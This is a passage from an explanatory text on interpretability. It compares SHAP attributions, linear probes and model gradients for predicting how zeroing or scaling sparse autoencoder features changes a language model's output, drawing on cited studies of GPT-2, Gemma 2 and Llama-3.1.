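This also explains why scores for single sentences predicted the direction of a feature's effect better than averaged scores did. With the linear probe, among the features active in a sentence, the correlation with the effect of setting a feature to zero was 0.14 for the sentence's own SHAP scores and −0.31 for the averages. The sentence's own scores were no better than the averages at predicting the size of the effect.

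Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. When they appended a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, this fell to 52%, barely better than chance. They infer that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. The position of the edit could also explain the difference, since an appended clause ends next to the token where they read the features, while a deleted word can be anywhere.

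Explaining the language model directly works much better than explaining a probe. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1, on tasks such as naming a country's language. They used the gradient of the model's own output to predict the effect of setting a feature to zero. Among features with any effect, the gradient gave the right sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe's figure is so low partly because the probe read only the last token. It predicted zero for features that were never active there, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

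The probe in the film review study predicted the language model's own output rather than human sentiment labels, so a better target would not have fixed the problem. A probe may read an activation that is only correlated with the one the output depends on, which is the same difficulty that duplicated columns cause in a table.

Gradients have the limits described earlier for small changes to a model's input. When Guo and colleagues increased a feature's activation by up to its highest observed value, the gradient still predicted the right sign of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that amount, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half its size in most cases.
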